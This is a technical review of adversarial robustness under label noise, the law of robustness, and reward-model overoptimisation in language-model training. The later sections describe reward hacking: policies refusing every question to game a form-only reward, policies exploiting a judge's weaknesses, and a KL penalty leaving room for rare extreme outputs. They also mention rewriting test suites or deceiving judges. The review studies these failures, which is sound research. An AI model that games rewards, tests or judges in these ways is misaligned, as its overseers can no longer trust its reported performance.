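This is the same argument as Peng and Yang's lower bound, applied to classes instead of numbers. It probably explains little of why real image classifiers are fragile, because photographs vary too much for a modest number of small balls to cover them. Sanyal and colleagues accept that networks are much more vulnerable in practice than memorised noise alone would make them. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves a stronger version of the theorem, but finds that naturally occurring label errors do less harm than uniformly random ones. Experiments with random labels may therefore overstate the effect in ordinary datasets.

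### Labels that robust training does not fit

Adversarial training is the most common defence. At each training step, it replaces the images with attacked versions and trains the network to give the original labels. TRADES is a variant that explicitly balances error on ordinary images against error on attacked ones.

Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST and trained one network normally and another adversarially, with attacks limited to changes of 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The ordinary network fitted every training label. The adversarially trained network failed to fit 997 labels, 994 of which were random.

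The adversarially trained network made almost all its errors on examples with random labels, but it still memorised most of the noise. MNIST has 60,000 training images, and about 9,000 of them received a random label. About 8,100 of those labels were wrong, and the network fitted nearly nine-tenths of them.

They also found genuine labelling mistakes in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Ordinary networks fitted these mistakes, and networks trained adversarially or with TRADES did not. However, the researchers found the mistakes by inspecting the training images that the robust networks got wrong, so this doesn't show how many other mistakes the robust networks memorised.

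Leaving examples unfitted can lower test accuracy, because an unusual but correctly labelled image looks much like a mislabelled one. If the training set contains only one picture of a rare kind of cat, a network has to memorise it to recognise similar cats in the test set. Robust training tends to leave such images unfitted. A ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, had 95.25% accuracy on unattacked test images after ordinary training. After adversarial training, its accuracy was 92.77% when the total (Euclidean) change to each image was limited to 0.25, and 81.62% when the limit was 1. Its accuracy on unattacked training images fell from 99.98% to 97.23% and 86.03%, respectively.

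### Simple boundaries and clean labels

Removing the wrong labels does not make a network robust. Sanyal and colleagues think part of the remaining vulnerability comes from a tendency to learn simple boundaries between classes. In their example, inputs lie near the points of a square grid, and the class depends on whether the coordinates of the nearest grid point add up to an even or an odd number. The data come only from around the points (a, a) and (a, a + 1).

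A straight diagonal line separates the two classes perfectly, but it passes within about 0.35 of each of these grid points. A checkerboard boundary stays 0.5 away from them, so it withstands larger attacks. Both boundaries can be equally accurate on test inputs from these regions. By VC dimension, the standard measure of flexibility in learning theory, the checkerboard's family of classifiers is no more flexible than the straight lines, even though the checkerboard looks more complex. Preferring straight boundaries would lead to the more fragile classifier even if every label were correct.

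More detailed labels improved robustness in one of their experiments. CIFAR-100 groups its hundred classes into twenty broader ones. They trained one ResNet-50 on the broad labels and another on the detailed labels, then added up the second network's scores within each broad class. The second network had a lower robust error at every attack strength. They suggest that it learned more meaningful features because it had to distinguish between images that share a broad label.

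*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) identifies another reason why clean labels are not enough. CIFAR-10 images vary very little along some directions, so a small attack can overwrite the information there. Yet a classifier that sees only those directions can still be very accurate on unattacked images. Because these directions do predict the label, ordinary training does not discourage a classifier from using them. This differs from the linear example, where the model used the weak directions to store noise.

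### Overfitting during adversarial training

An ordinary image classifier usually keeps improving, or at least gets no worse, as training continues. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained networks do get worse. Their robust error on test images falls until soon after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate (the size of the training steps), then rises while robust error on the training images continues to fall. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting.

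The table gives results for attacks with a limit of 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. "Best" is the point in training with the lowest robust test error, and "end" is the average over the last five epochs. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Robust error, best | Robust error, end | Ordinary error, best | Ordinary error, end |
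|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0 | 45.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| ImageNet | 62.7 | 85.5 | 37.0 | 50.5 |

On the first three datasets, ordinary error fell slightly while robust error rose by 6.6 to 8.2 percentage points. Anyone who used ordinary test error to decide when to stop training would have stopped too late. This is a more severe version of the problem with Peng and Yang's fuel-economy network.

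Early stopping works if the held-out images are attacked too. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images held out, a ResNet18 reached a robust error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at the best point in training. Early stopping also made plain adversarial training competitive with newer methods. TRADES had a published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which researchers considered a substantial improvement. Rice and colleagues stopped plain adversarial training at its best point and got 42.3% with the same network design and attack. When they let TRADES run to the end, its robust error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%, so much of the apparent progress over plain adversarial training had come from stopping at a good time. They chose the stopping points for these comparisons on the test set, but the result with held-out images suggests that this made little difference.

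Other kinds of regularisation helped less. With the best penalty found on the squared weights, the ResNet18 ended training with a robust error of 55.2%, though it had reached 46.4% earlier in the same run. Masking out patches of the training images gave a final error of 48.8%, and blending pairs of images gave 49.1%. In linear regression, a tuned penalty removes the double-descent peak, but here a penalty strong enough to stop the overfitting also stopped the network from learning well.

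Only extra data clearly improved on early stopping. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier, the lowest robust error during training was 40.2%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* also finds that more training data reliably improves robustness on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

### What width did

Rice and colleagues also varied the width of the networks. Robust error at the end of training followed a double-descent curve as width increased. The lowest robust error reached during training kept falling with width, so wider networks were more robust if training stopped at that point. But at every width, robust error was much higher by the end of training, so even the wider networks overfitted.

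Widening a network and training it longer both raise its effective model complexity, as Nakkiran and colleagues define it. But greater width lowered robust error, the error rate on adversarially perturbed inputs, while longer training raised it.

One plausible reason is that adversarial training teaches a network to predict the training label throughout a neighbourhood of each image. An ordinary network can fit a wrong label by giving the wrong answer only very close to that image, but an adversarially trained network that fits the label has to give the wrong answer across the whole neighbourhood. Rice and colleagues do not test this explanation.

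Later networks, which are larger and trained on far more data, are considerably more robust. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a stronger set of attacks with the same limit of 8/255. Ordinary accuracy on this dataset is close to 100%. They extrapolated that robust accuracy would grow slowly with model size and data and level off near 90%. Human accuracy also levelled off near 90% in a small test, because some attacked images no longer showed the original object.

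### The law of robustness

These experiments suggest that robustness takes large networks, and there is a theorem to the same effect. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a model with p parameters trained on n examples with d input values each. The labels lie between −1 and 1 and contain noise of variance s². If the model's mean squared training error is at most s² − e, for some positive e, then with high probability

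Lipschitz constant ≥ C (e/s) √(nd/p)

Here C stands for constants and logarithmic factors. A training error below s² means the model has fitted some of the noise. Fitting noise therefore takes about n parameters, but fitting it smoothly, with a Lipschitz constant that stays bounded, takes about nd.

The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The noise variance is positive. Otherwise, the true function itself might be smooth and fit every label.
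- The parameters are not extremely large, and a small change in them changes the function only a little.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or are a mixture of groups that do. This means that the output of any function with Lipschitz constant L stays close to its average: the probability of a deviation of t or more is at most 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), for some constant c.

For example, isoperimetry holds for points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions. Almost any two of these points are far apart, yet a smooth function gives nearly the same output at almost all of them.

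The proof begins with one fixed function and random labels of −1 and 1. Because of isoperimetry, a function with Lipschitz constant L cannot be near 1 on many inputs and near −1 on many others, so the probability that it fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. The probability that at least one of them fits is therefore at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless p is at least nd/L². Rearranging this gives the lower bound on L, which is about √(nd/p).

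The bound still applies to a small network made by compressing a large one, because the proof covers every function the small network can represent. Early stopping avoids the bound because a model that has not yet fit the noise does not meet the theorem's condition. Bubeck and Sellke cite the experiments of Rice and colleagues as confirmation that this works.

### How many parameters for CIFAR-10?

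CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, each with 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so nd is about 154 million. The law suggests that a network would need about 150 million parameters to fit noisy labels smoothly. A ResNet18 has about 11 million, which makes √(nd/p) about 3.7.

The estimate of 150 million parameters is unreliable. Neighbouring pixels are similar and most combinations of pixel values look nothing like a photograph, so the images occupy a region with far fewer dimensions than 3,072. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with this smaller "effective dimension" in place of d, and prove it in some cases. They cite estimates of slightly more than 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. If the effective dimension of CIFAR-10 were 40, the law would require only 2 million parameters.

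Bubeck and Sellke tried the calculation on MNIST, using published results from adversarially trained networks of different sizes. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at 3 million. For an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law suggests between 1 million and 10 million parameters. This range is a closer match than 60,000, the number of training examples, but Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative. They had to guess both the effective dimension and the noise level. The experiments also measured robust accuracy on test images rather than the Lipschitz constant, and limited how much each pixel could change rather than the total size of the change.

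Bubeck and Sellke suggest that robust networks for ImageNet might need 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, when the robust networks of the time had 100 million to 1 billion. If so, ImageNet lacked robust models simply because networks were too small. The estimate assumes an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the 200,000 values in an image. With the published estimate of 40 for that dimension, the requirement would be about 560 million parameters, which networks had already reached. They warn that such published estimates may not suit their theorem, because data packed into a smaller region behave as if they had more dimensions.

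In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023) remove the assumption about the inputs. For any distribution within a ball of radius 1, they prove a weaker bound of order √(n/p), which no longer depends on the dimension. This bound would allow a smooth fit with about as many parameters as examples. They consider this more consistent with practice, since networks with about a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly.

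They also prove that any function that fits the noise, however many parameters it has, has a Lipschitz constant of at least order n^(1/d). As more points fill a fixed space, nearest neighbours get closer but noise still makes their labels differ, so the function has to change more steeply between them. For 50,000 examples, n^(1/d) is 1.3 in 40 dimensions and 2.9 in 10, so the bound matters mainly for data with few dimensions. Wu and colleagues suggest that removing training data might sometimes improve robustness. The experiments in which more data helped do not contradict this, because the theorem applies only to models that fit the noise.

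### Why the law does not make large models robust

Under the law, a model with p far below nd cannot fit the noise smoothly with any setting of its parameters. Smooth fits may exist when p is above nd, and Bubeck and Sellke construct one by placing a smooth bump of the right height at each training input. But the theorem does not show that training will find a smooth fit rather than one of the steep fits the same network can represent.

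Some models have no smooth fit at any size. A linear model has one parameter per input value, so p = d and the bound is √n however many features there are. If the inputs have length 1 and equal variance in all directions, with far more directions than examples, the minimum-norm solution needs weights of length about s√n to fit the noise, which is the rate in the law. Adding features increases the number of parameters and the input dimension equally, which is why the linear example could have a hundred parameters per training point and still be fragile, as in the theorem of Hao and Zhang.

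von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, extend the law to classifiers. The Lipschitz constant is a poor measure for a classifier, because doubling all its scores doubles the constant without changing any decision. They use the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the decision changes, which they call class stability. They prove that a classifier with about as many parameters as examples cannot fit noisy labels and also have high stability, and that achieving both takes on the order of nd parameters.

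Von Berg and colleagues then trained fully connected and convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10, and fully connected ones on MNIST, to at least 99% training accuracy. Stability rose with width and levelled off for the widest networks. This is some evidence that ordinary training takes advantage of extra parameters. But the fully connected networks were only about 50% accurate on CIFAR-10 test images, and a large distance to the decision boundary doesn't help when the classification is wrong. They leave open whether having enough parameters is sufficient for robustness. They cite a 2023 result by Bombari and co-authors that it is sufficient for regression with very wide networks of the neural-tangent-kernel type, but not for models that fit weights on fixed random features.

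### A test with 100 networks

A smooth fit to the training data might still perform badly on new images under attack. Bubeck and Sellke called the connection between training error, smoothness and robust error on new data a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (Mandal, Varadarajan and colleagues, February 2026) proved part of the connection. If a function has Lipschitz constant L and a mean squared training error of R, attacks of size a can raise that error by at most 2La√R + L²a². For L = 1, R = 0.04 and a = 0.1, the increase is at most 0.05. The paper also shows that measuring error under attack at most doubles the complexity of the class of smooth functions, measured by how well the class can fit random signs. It concludes that requiring low robust error on new data does not change the order of the Lipschitz constant needed to fit the noise.

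They then measured how steepness depends on data and model size in 100 convolutional networks trained on MNIST. They used 1,000 to 10,000 training images and about 25,000 to 2.4 million parameters, and trained each network until its test loss had failed to improve for ten epochs. The measured Lipschitz constant grew as

n^0.16 × p^0.03

The law of robustness has exponents of 0.5 for the number of training examples (n) and −0.5 for the number of parameters (p). The bound from Wu and colleagues that ignores model size has an exponent of 0.1 for n, if MNIST has an effective dimension of 10. The experiment's results were therefore closer to that bound, and larger networks were not smoother.

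This is weak evidence against the law, however. The exact Lipschitz constant of a network is too hard to compute, so Mandal and colleagues used the steepest slope between any two training images, which only gives a lower bound on it. They also squeezed the outputs into the range from −1 to 1. Once a network fits its labels confidently, the steepest slope is therefore roughly 2 divided by the distance between the two closest images from different classes. That distance shrinks as the dataset grows but does not depend on the network, so the measurement would show almost no effect of p even if larger networks were much smoother between the training images. The training labels had no added noise, and training stopped when the test loss got worse, which does not guarantee that a network has fitted the noise. A better test would add label noise, train to an exact fit and search for steep slopes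 away from the training images.

### Theorems in which both sides are right

Chen and colleagues showed that overfitting can be benign under moderate attacks, but their result covers only linear classifiers. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and Arora, 2024) proves a similar result for two-layer networks, and the 2026 paper on vision transformers makes a similar argument for simplified transformers.

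Hassani and Javanmard (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*. They calculated the robust error of adversarially trained regression on random features, as the numbers of examples, input dimensions and parameters grow in proportion. In their model, having many more parameters than examples can make robust error worse.

The difference comes largely from the data and from how each side counts errors. The benign results concern classes that form well-separated groups in a high-dimensional space. An example that is not from these papers shows why that helps. Suppose there are 50 training examples with 10,000 features each, and five of the examples have the wrong label. The centres of the two classes lie on opposite sides of the origin, each 10 away from it, and every feature has random noise with variance 1. A simple linear classifier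 reverses the sign of the examples labelled as the second class, then uses the average of all the examples as its weights.

This classifier fits all 50 labels because each example contributes to the weights and the examples are nearly perpendicular. A typical new input is 4.9 standard deviations on the correct side of the boundary, so the error rate is below one in a million. An attacker who can move the input a distance of 2 reduces this margin to 2.9, which raises the error rate to only about 0.2%. Fitting the noise still makes the classifier easier to attack. Moving the input a distance of 5 fools it about half the time, whereas the ideal classifier would still have a margin of 5 after the same attack. An attack is "moderate" if it is small enough, relative to the separation between the classes, that the classifier still rarely errs.

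In regression, every change in the prediction counts as error, so there is no margin within which a change is harmless. Hassani and Javanmard also use random features that stay fixed during training, so their model can't learn features that are less sensitive to attacks. Bombari and co-authors found that extra parameters don't make the same kind of model robust.

Like the networks in the theorems on benign overfitting, image networks learn their features and predict classes. But at a perturbation limit of 8/255, CIFAR-10 does not seem to have the separation those theorems need, since continued training raised robust error by eight percentage points. Rice and colleagues also saw no harm from excess parameters at the widths they tried. The widest networks had the lowest robust error, as long as training stopped early enough.

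## Does a larger reward model resist optimisation better?

Gao and colleagues ran the main controlled experiment on whether size protects a reward model against optimisation, the way width helped protect image classifiers against attacks. They varied the size of the reward model, used the same policy and amount of data each time, and measured how far the policy could move before the gold reward began to fall.

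### A large model in place of human judges

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward because human labels would have cost too much. It scored 100,000 pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same prompt, and the answer with the higher score always counted as the preferred one. They held back 10,000 of these comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the other 90,000. Two even smaller proxies did barely better than chance, and the analysis leaves them out.

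Each proxy then served as the reward for optimising the same policy, a language model with 1.2 billion parameters already trained on human examples to follow instructions. The optimisation method was either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, with n up to 60,000. Gold scores are in standard deviations, and the starting policy's average is zero.

One example uses a proxy with 12 million parameters and the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one the proxy scored highest was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 answers, it was a tornado. The top proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold score dropped to −0.34. Among 30,000 answers, it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for single prompts are this erratic, and a smooth pattern appears only in the average over many prompts.

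### Where the gold reward peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The average gold reward closely followed these curves:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α measures how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β measures how quickly further optimisation erodes the gain. Both must be fitted separately for each method. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error. They chose the first using values of n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, but it also correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot hold very close to the starting policy.

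The gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives the distance, α/(2β), as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β exp(α/β − 1).

As a hypothetical example, two proxies might both have an α of 0.8 for best-of-n, but one has a β of 0.2 and the other a β of 0.1.

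| n | d | Gold reward, β = 0.2 | Gold reward, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.76 | 1.35 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.53 | 1.53 |

With the first proxy, the gold reward peaks at n = 147 and has lost a third of its gain by n = 60,000. Halving β doubles both the height of the peak and its distance from the start. The second peak is therefore at d = 4, which would take about 24 million samples to reach. An experiment that stopped at 60,000 would not show any overoptimisation.

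Reinforcement learning is even more sensitive to β. If α is 0.8, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 7.4 to 28 nats and raises its height from 1.09 to 1.59.

### What a larger proxy changed

For both methods, β fell smoothly as the proxies grew, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of parameter count. For reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on size, so the gold score peaked later and higher with a larger proxy. For best-of-n, α also changed smoothly, and larger proxies again led to better gold scores.

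Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to different kinds of Goodhart's law. The proxy score rises roughly linearly with d, and they suggest regressional Goodhart explains why the gold reward rises more slowly from the start. They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, which would mean larger proxies are more reliable on outputs unlike those in their training data. The experiment did not separate the two causes, so this is an interpretation of the fitted curves.

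Size may also have helped because the gold model belongs to the same family as the proxies, so a larger proxy is more like the model it is trained to imitate. A reward model trained on human comparisons does not, as it gets larger, become more like a person in the same way. Gao and colleagues warn that correlations between reward models might keep the results from transferring to real human feedback.

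### More comparisons, or the same ones again

More data also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimisation, although α and β did not follow such a clean trend. Proxies of every size performed close to chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that, all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

Gao and colleagues checked whether the small datasets had given too few training steps by training on 2,000 comparisons for four passes and on 8,000 for one. Repeating the data did not improve the gold score over a single pass, but adding fresh data improved it substantially. The held-out loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Repetition did no visible harm, but these proxies had learned so little that the comparison is almost no evidence about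 overfitting in a good reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for the missing trend in data size. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used best-of-n with n up to 8,192. The highest gold reward that each proxy reached grew linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This form fitted all three sizes, and still fitted the two smaller proxies when about a third of the labels were flipped. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, it explained 99.2% of the variation, but plain log M explained 99.0%, so the square root is uncertain. In either case, returns diminish quickly, since 500 times as much data raises √(log M) by only 40%.

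Their explanation treats each possible output as having an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. If a policy moves at most K nats from a starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards, its gain is at most

σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, and the policy can only guess about the rest. With 90,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the limit is about 7.5 nats, and moving further gains nothing. The implication is that developers should let the policy move further as they collect more comparisons, but only in proportion to their logarithm. Real reward models do generalise from one output to similar ones, which this theory leaves out, so the good fit may owe something to luck.

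### Changing the optimisation instead

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how hard different methods optimise, since a policy can change in many ways unrelated to the reward. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

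They ran most of their reinforcement learning without a penalty on KL divergence. When they added one, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each, the policy got a higher proxy score at any given KL divergence but no measurable improvement in gold score. The penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. They caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. Whether a penalty can help in principle depends largely on how heavy-tailed the reward errors are.

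Another option is to collect fresh comparisons during training and fit a new reward model to them. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the reinforcement-learning formula gives an extra gold reward of βd log k. This gain comes entirely from resetting the erosion that β measures, so the losses reflected in α remain. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which must fail for large k because it implies unlimited gains.

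### Why this is not a test of double descent

The gold reward improved steadily as the proxy reward model got larger, and the damage did not peak at an intermediate size. The experiment was not designed to test for double descent, so the lack of a peak does not show that reward models are free of it.

The labels contained no random noise, because they always favoured the answer with the higher gold-model score. Differences in score that the proxy could not fit may still have acted like noise, since a proxy with 3 million parameters probably cannot reproduce all the scores of a model with 6 billion. But this effect shrinks as the proxy grows, which would by itself produce a steady improvement.

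The paper gives no evidence that any proxy fitted its training comparisons exactly. The test of four passes "instead of 1" suggests that a single pass was normal, and a model that sees each comparison once has little opportunity to memorise it. Even the smallest proxy had 33 parameters for every comparison, and the largest had 33,000. With that many parameters, proxies trained to an exact fit would probably have been well past the interpolation threshold, where double descent predicts that larger models do better. Larger models are also expected to do better with early stopping, which would apply if every proxy stopped training before it fitted the data. A proper test of double descent would add label noise, train each proxy until it fits every comparison, and include sizes on both sides of the threshold.

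The later experiments have the same gap. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reproduced the effects of proxy size and data size with open models and 25% label noise. Aouad and colleagues also used noisy labels but trained for only one pass over the data.

In these experiments, smaller reward models were easier to overoptimise, which counts against simplifying a proxy by giving it fewer parameters. All the proxies had learned from large amounts of ordinary text before training on comparisons, so a larger one probably started with better features as well as more of them. In linear regression, this is when the largest models can beat the best small one.

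### Larger judges for creative writing

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports the closest recent equivalent. Its reward models were judges, which are language models that read two stories and name the better one. The gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on votes on Reddit stories, labelled the training data for smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At each training step, a policy wrote two stories for a prompt, a small judge picked one, and the update made the policy more likely to write stories like the one picked.

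They trained some judges to give a verdict immediately and others to write out their reasoning first. With a policy of 4 billion parameters, larger immediate judges led to stories that the gold judge rated higher, even when the judge was larger than the policy. In a fit across all their runs with immediate judges, doubling the judge's size added about 136 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 69% of direct comparisons. The benefit was less consistent for reasoning judges, where the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

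Most of the best policies reached their highest gold score within the last 40 of about 460 training steps. Larger judges produced better policies over that range, but the runs were too short to show how those judges would perform under much more optimisation.

Overoptimisation did appear with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from that judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

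Comparing the two kinds of judge is more informative than comparing sizes. At every size, reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than immediate judges did on held-out pairs of human-written stories, but training against immediate judges produced the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. Among checkpoints of a single reasoning judge, one with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. Gao and colleagues had suggested that two reward models with the same held-out loss would be equally robust whatever their size and amount of data, and found weak evidence for this. That may be true of models trained in the same way, but it does not seem to hold across different training methods.

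The gold judge's scores are a weak measure of writing quality. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best-rated policy began with the same line. The gold judge also gave immediate verdicts and came from the same model family as the small judges, so it may have favoured the small judges that gave immediate verdicts too. A different model compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred the policies trained by immediate judges in 42 of them, about half.

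### A 20-billion-parameter model that lost to smaller ones

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, June 2026) seems to contradict the idea that larger reward models have an advantage. This benchmark contains 1,203 pairs of answers, each with one good answer and one with a flaw that a reward model might miss. Some flawed answers cite invented court cases, and others omit caveats that a careful lawyer would include. The benchmark measures how often eight openly available reward models score the good answer higher.

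| Reward model | Parameters | Good answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 0.6 billion | 67.5% |
| InternLM2 | 1.8 billion | 70.0% |
| GRM (Llama 3.2) | 3 billion | 74.2% |
| Skywork V2 (Llama 3.2) | 3 billion | 82.8% |
| RM-Mistral | 7 billion | 71.0% |
| FsfairX (Llama 3) | 8 billion | 71.8% |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 8 billion | 84.1% |
| InternLM2 | 20 billion | 79.9% |

The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, lost to one with 3 billion and one with 8 billion. But those models came from other families, which differ in their underlying language model, comparison data and training method. In the table, the two 3-billion-parameter models differ by almost nine percentage points even though they start from the same language model. So we can't tell from a comparison across families whether the largest model lost because size does not help or because its training was worse.

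The two InternLM2 models are the fairest comparison of size, and the larger one scored ten points higher. It did better on ten of the thirteen types of flaw, the same on one, and worse on two (heavier legal jargon and superfluous citations). Two models are weak evidence, but the result agrees with the controlled experiments.

The benchmark varied the size of the reward model, as Gao and colleagues did, but without optimising anything against it. A language model wrote many of the flawed answers in advance, and all eight reward models were tested on the same ones. Training would instead push a policy towards the particular errors of its own reward model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test what happens in training. They also made all eight models more accurate on their weakest categories, by 21 points on average, by removing a few directions from the final layer. The number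 of parameters is therefore not the only thing that affects how easily a reward model can be fooled.

### When the policy grows instead

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found no sign that the larger one exploited the same reward model faster. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimisation, but the KL divergence at which gold reward peaked and the gap between proxy and gold scores were almost the same for both policies. The results were similar with a small proxy reward model and a large one, but two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

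Raychev and colleagues tested policies of four sizes with the same 4-billion-parameter judge. With an immediate judge, larger policies did better. With a reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest peak, but at about step 130, compared with step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy. The larger policy may have found the judge's weaknesses sooner, though each setting had only one run.

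Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, also scaled the policy, using models that take both images and text. The reward was one of three written rules, so it had no size to vary. The policy received an image and a question, and had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. The first rule checked only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusing. The second also checked for keywords from a reference answer, and the third added keyword checks for details in the image. A much larger model then judged how many responses were reward hacking, that is, earning reward without doing the task properly.

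| Policy size | Form only | With answer keywords | With image keywords too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger policies hacked less under every rule, but a better rule reduced hacking more than a large increase in size did. A policy of 4 billion parameters trained with answer keywords hacked less than one of 32 billion trained on form alone. The most detailed rule was worse than the second rule at every size, because a policy could satisfy the image check by mentioning objects without really using the image.

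Using a larger policy did not end the problem either. Under the form-only rule, 54.9% of the largest policy's responses were worse than those it gave before reinforcement learning. Under the rule with answer keywords, the share was still 26.4%. A separate test rewarded a single exact refusal phrase and penalised everything else. In that test, the effect of size depended on the training algorithm. From 2 to 8 billion parameters, hacking fell from 67% to 46% with one algorithm but stayed at 67% to 68% with another.

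These results are in tension with the survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, which sets out to explain why reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites evidence on both sides. In one earlier study, more capable agents often reached a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward. In another, a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion. The second study used direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Because a single network served as both policy and reward, we can't tell whether the difference came from a larger policy or a larger reward model.

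The difference may lie in how hard the flaw is to exploit. Refusing every question takes no skill, so even the smallest policy in the multimodal study could do it, while a larger one was more able to earn the reward as intended. Rewriting a test suite or deceiving a careful judge takes skill that small policies lack. If so, a larger policy would exploit easy flaws less and hard ones more, and experiments with easy exploits would make scale look safer than it is.

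## Penalising distance from the starting policy when reward errors are heavy-tailed

The most common way to restrict the policy is to subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, so that training maximises

average proxy reward − β × KL divergence from the starting policy

A larger penalty weight β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked no better than stopping training early, but in theory its usefulness depends on how common extreme errors are in the proxy reward.

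### What the penalty limits and what it leaves free

The policy that maximises this objective multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(proxy reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses this formula to explain how optimisation goes wrong. With β = 0.1, if one output scores 0.5 higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises about 148-fold. An output that started a million times rarer than another would need to score about 1.4 higher to become equally likely.

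The penalty therefore keeps outputs rare if the starting policy hardly ever produced them, unless the proxy scores them far above the rest. When two outputs were equally likely at the start, their relative probability after training depends only on their proxy scores. If the starting policy pads half its answers and the reward model gives padded answers higher scores, the penalty does little to stop the policy from padding all of them, because that change adds only log 2, or about 0.7 nats, to the KL divergence.

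The penalty also applies to an average over all outputs, so a policy can behave normally almost all the time, do something extreme on rare occasions, and still have a low KL divergence.

### A huge reward for almost no divergence

Raising the total probability of a set of outputs from q to a adds about a log(a/q) nats to the KL divergence from the starting policy. If a is 0.001 and q is 10⁻¹², the increase is 0.001 × log(10⁹), or about 0.02 nats. The policy then produces these outputs a billion times as often as before, but still only once in a thousand answers.

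Suppose these are the outputs whose reward the proxy overestimates most. If the errors follow a standard normal distribution, the largest 10⁻¹² of them average about 7.2, so the shift adds about 0.007 to the average reward. If the probability of an error above x falls as 1/x², the same outputs have errors of at least a million, and the shift adds at least 1,000.

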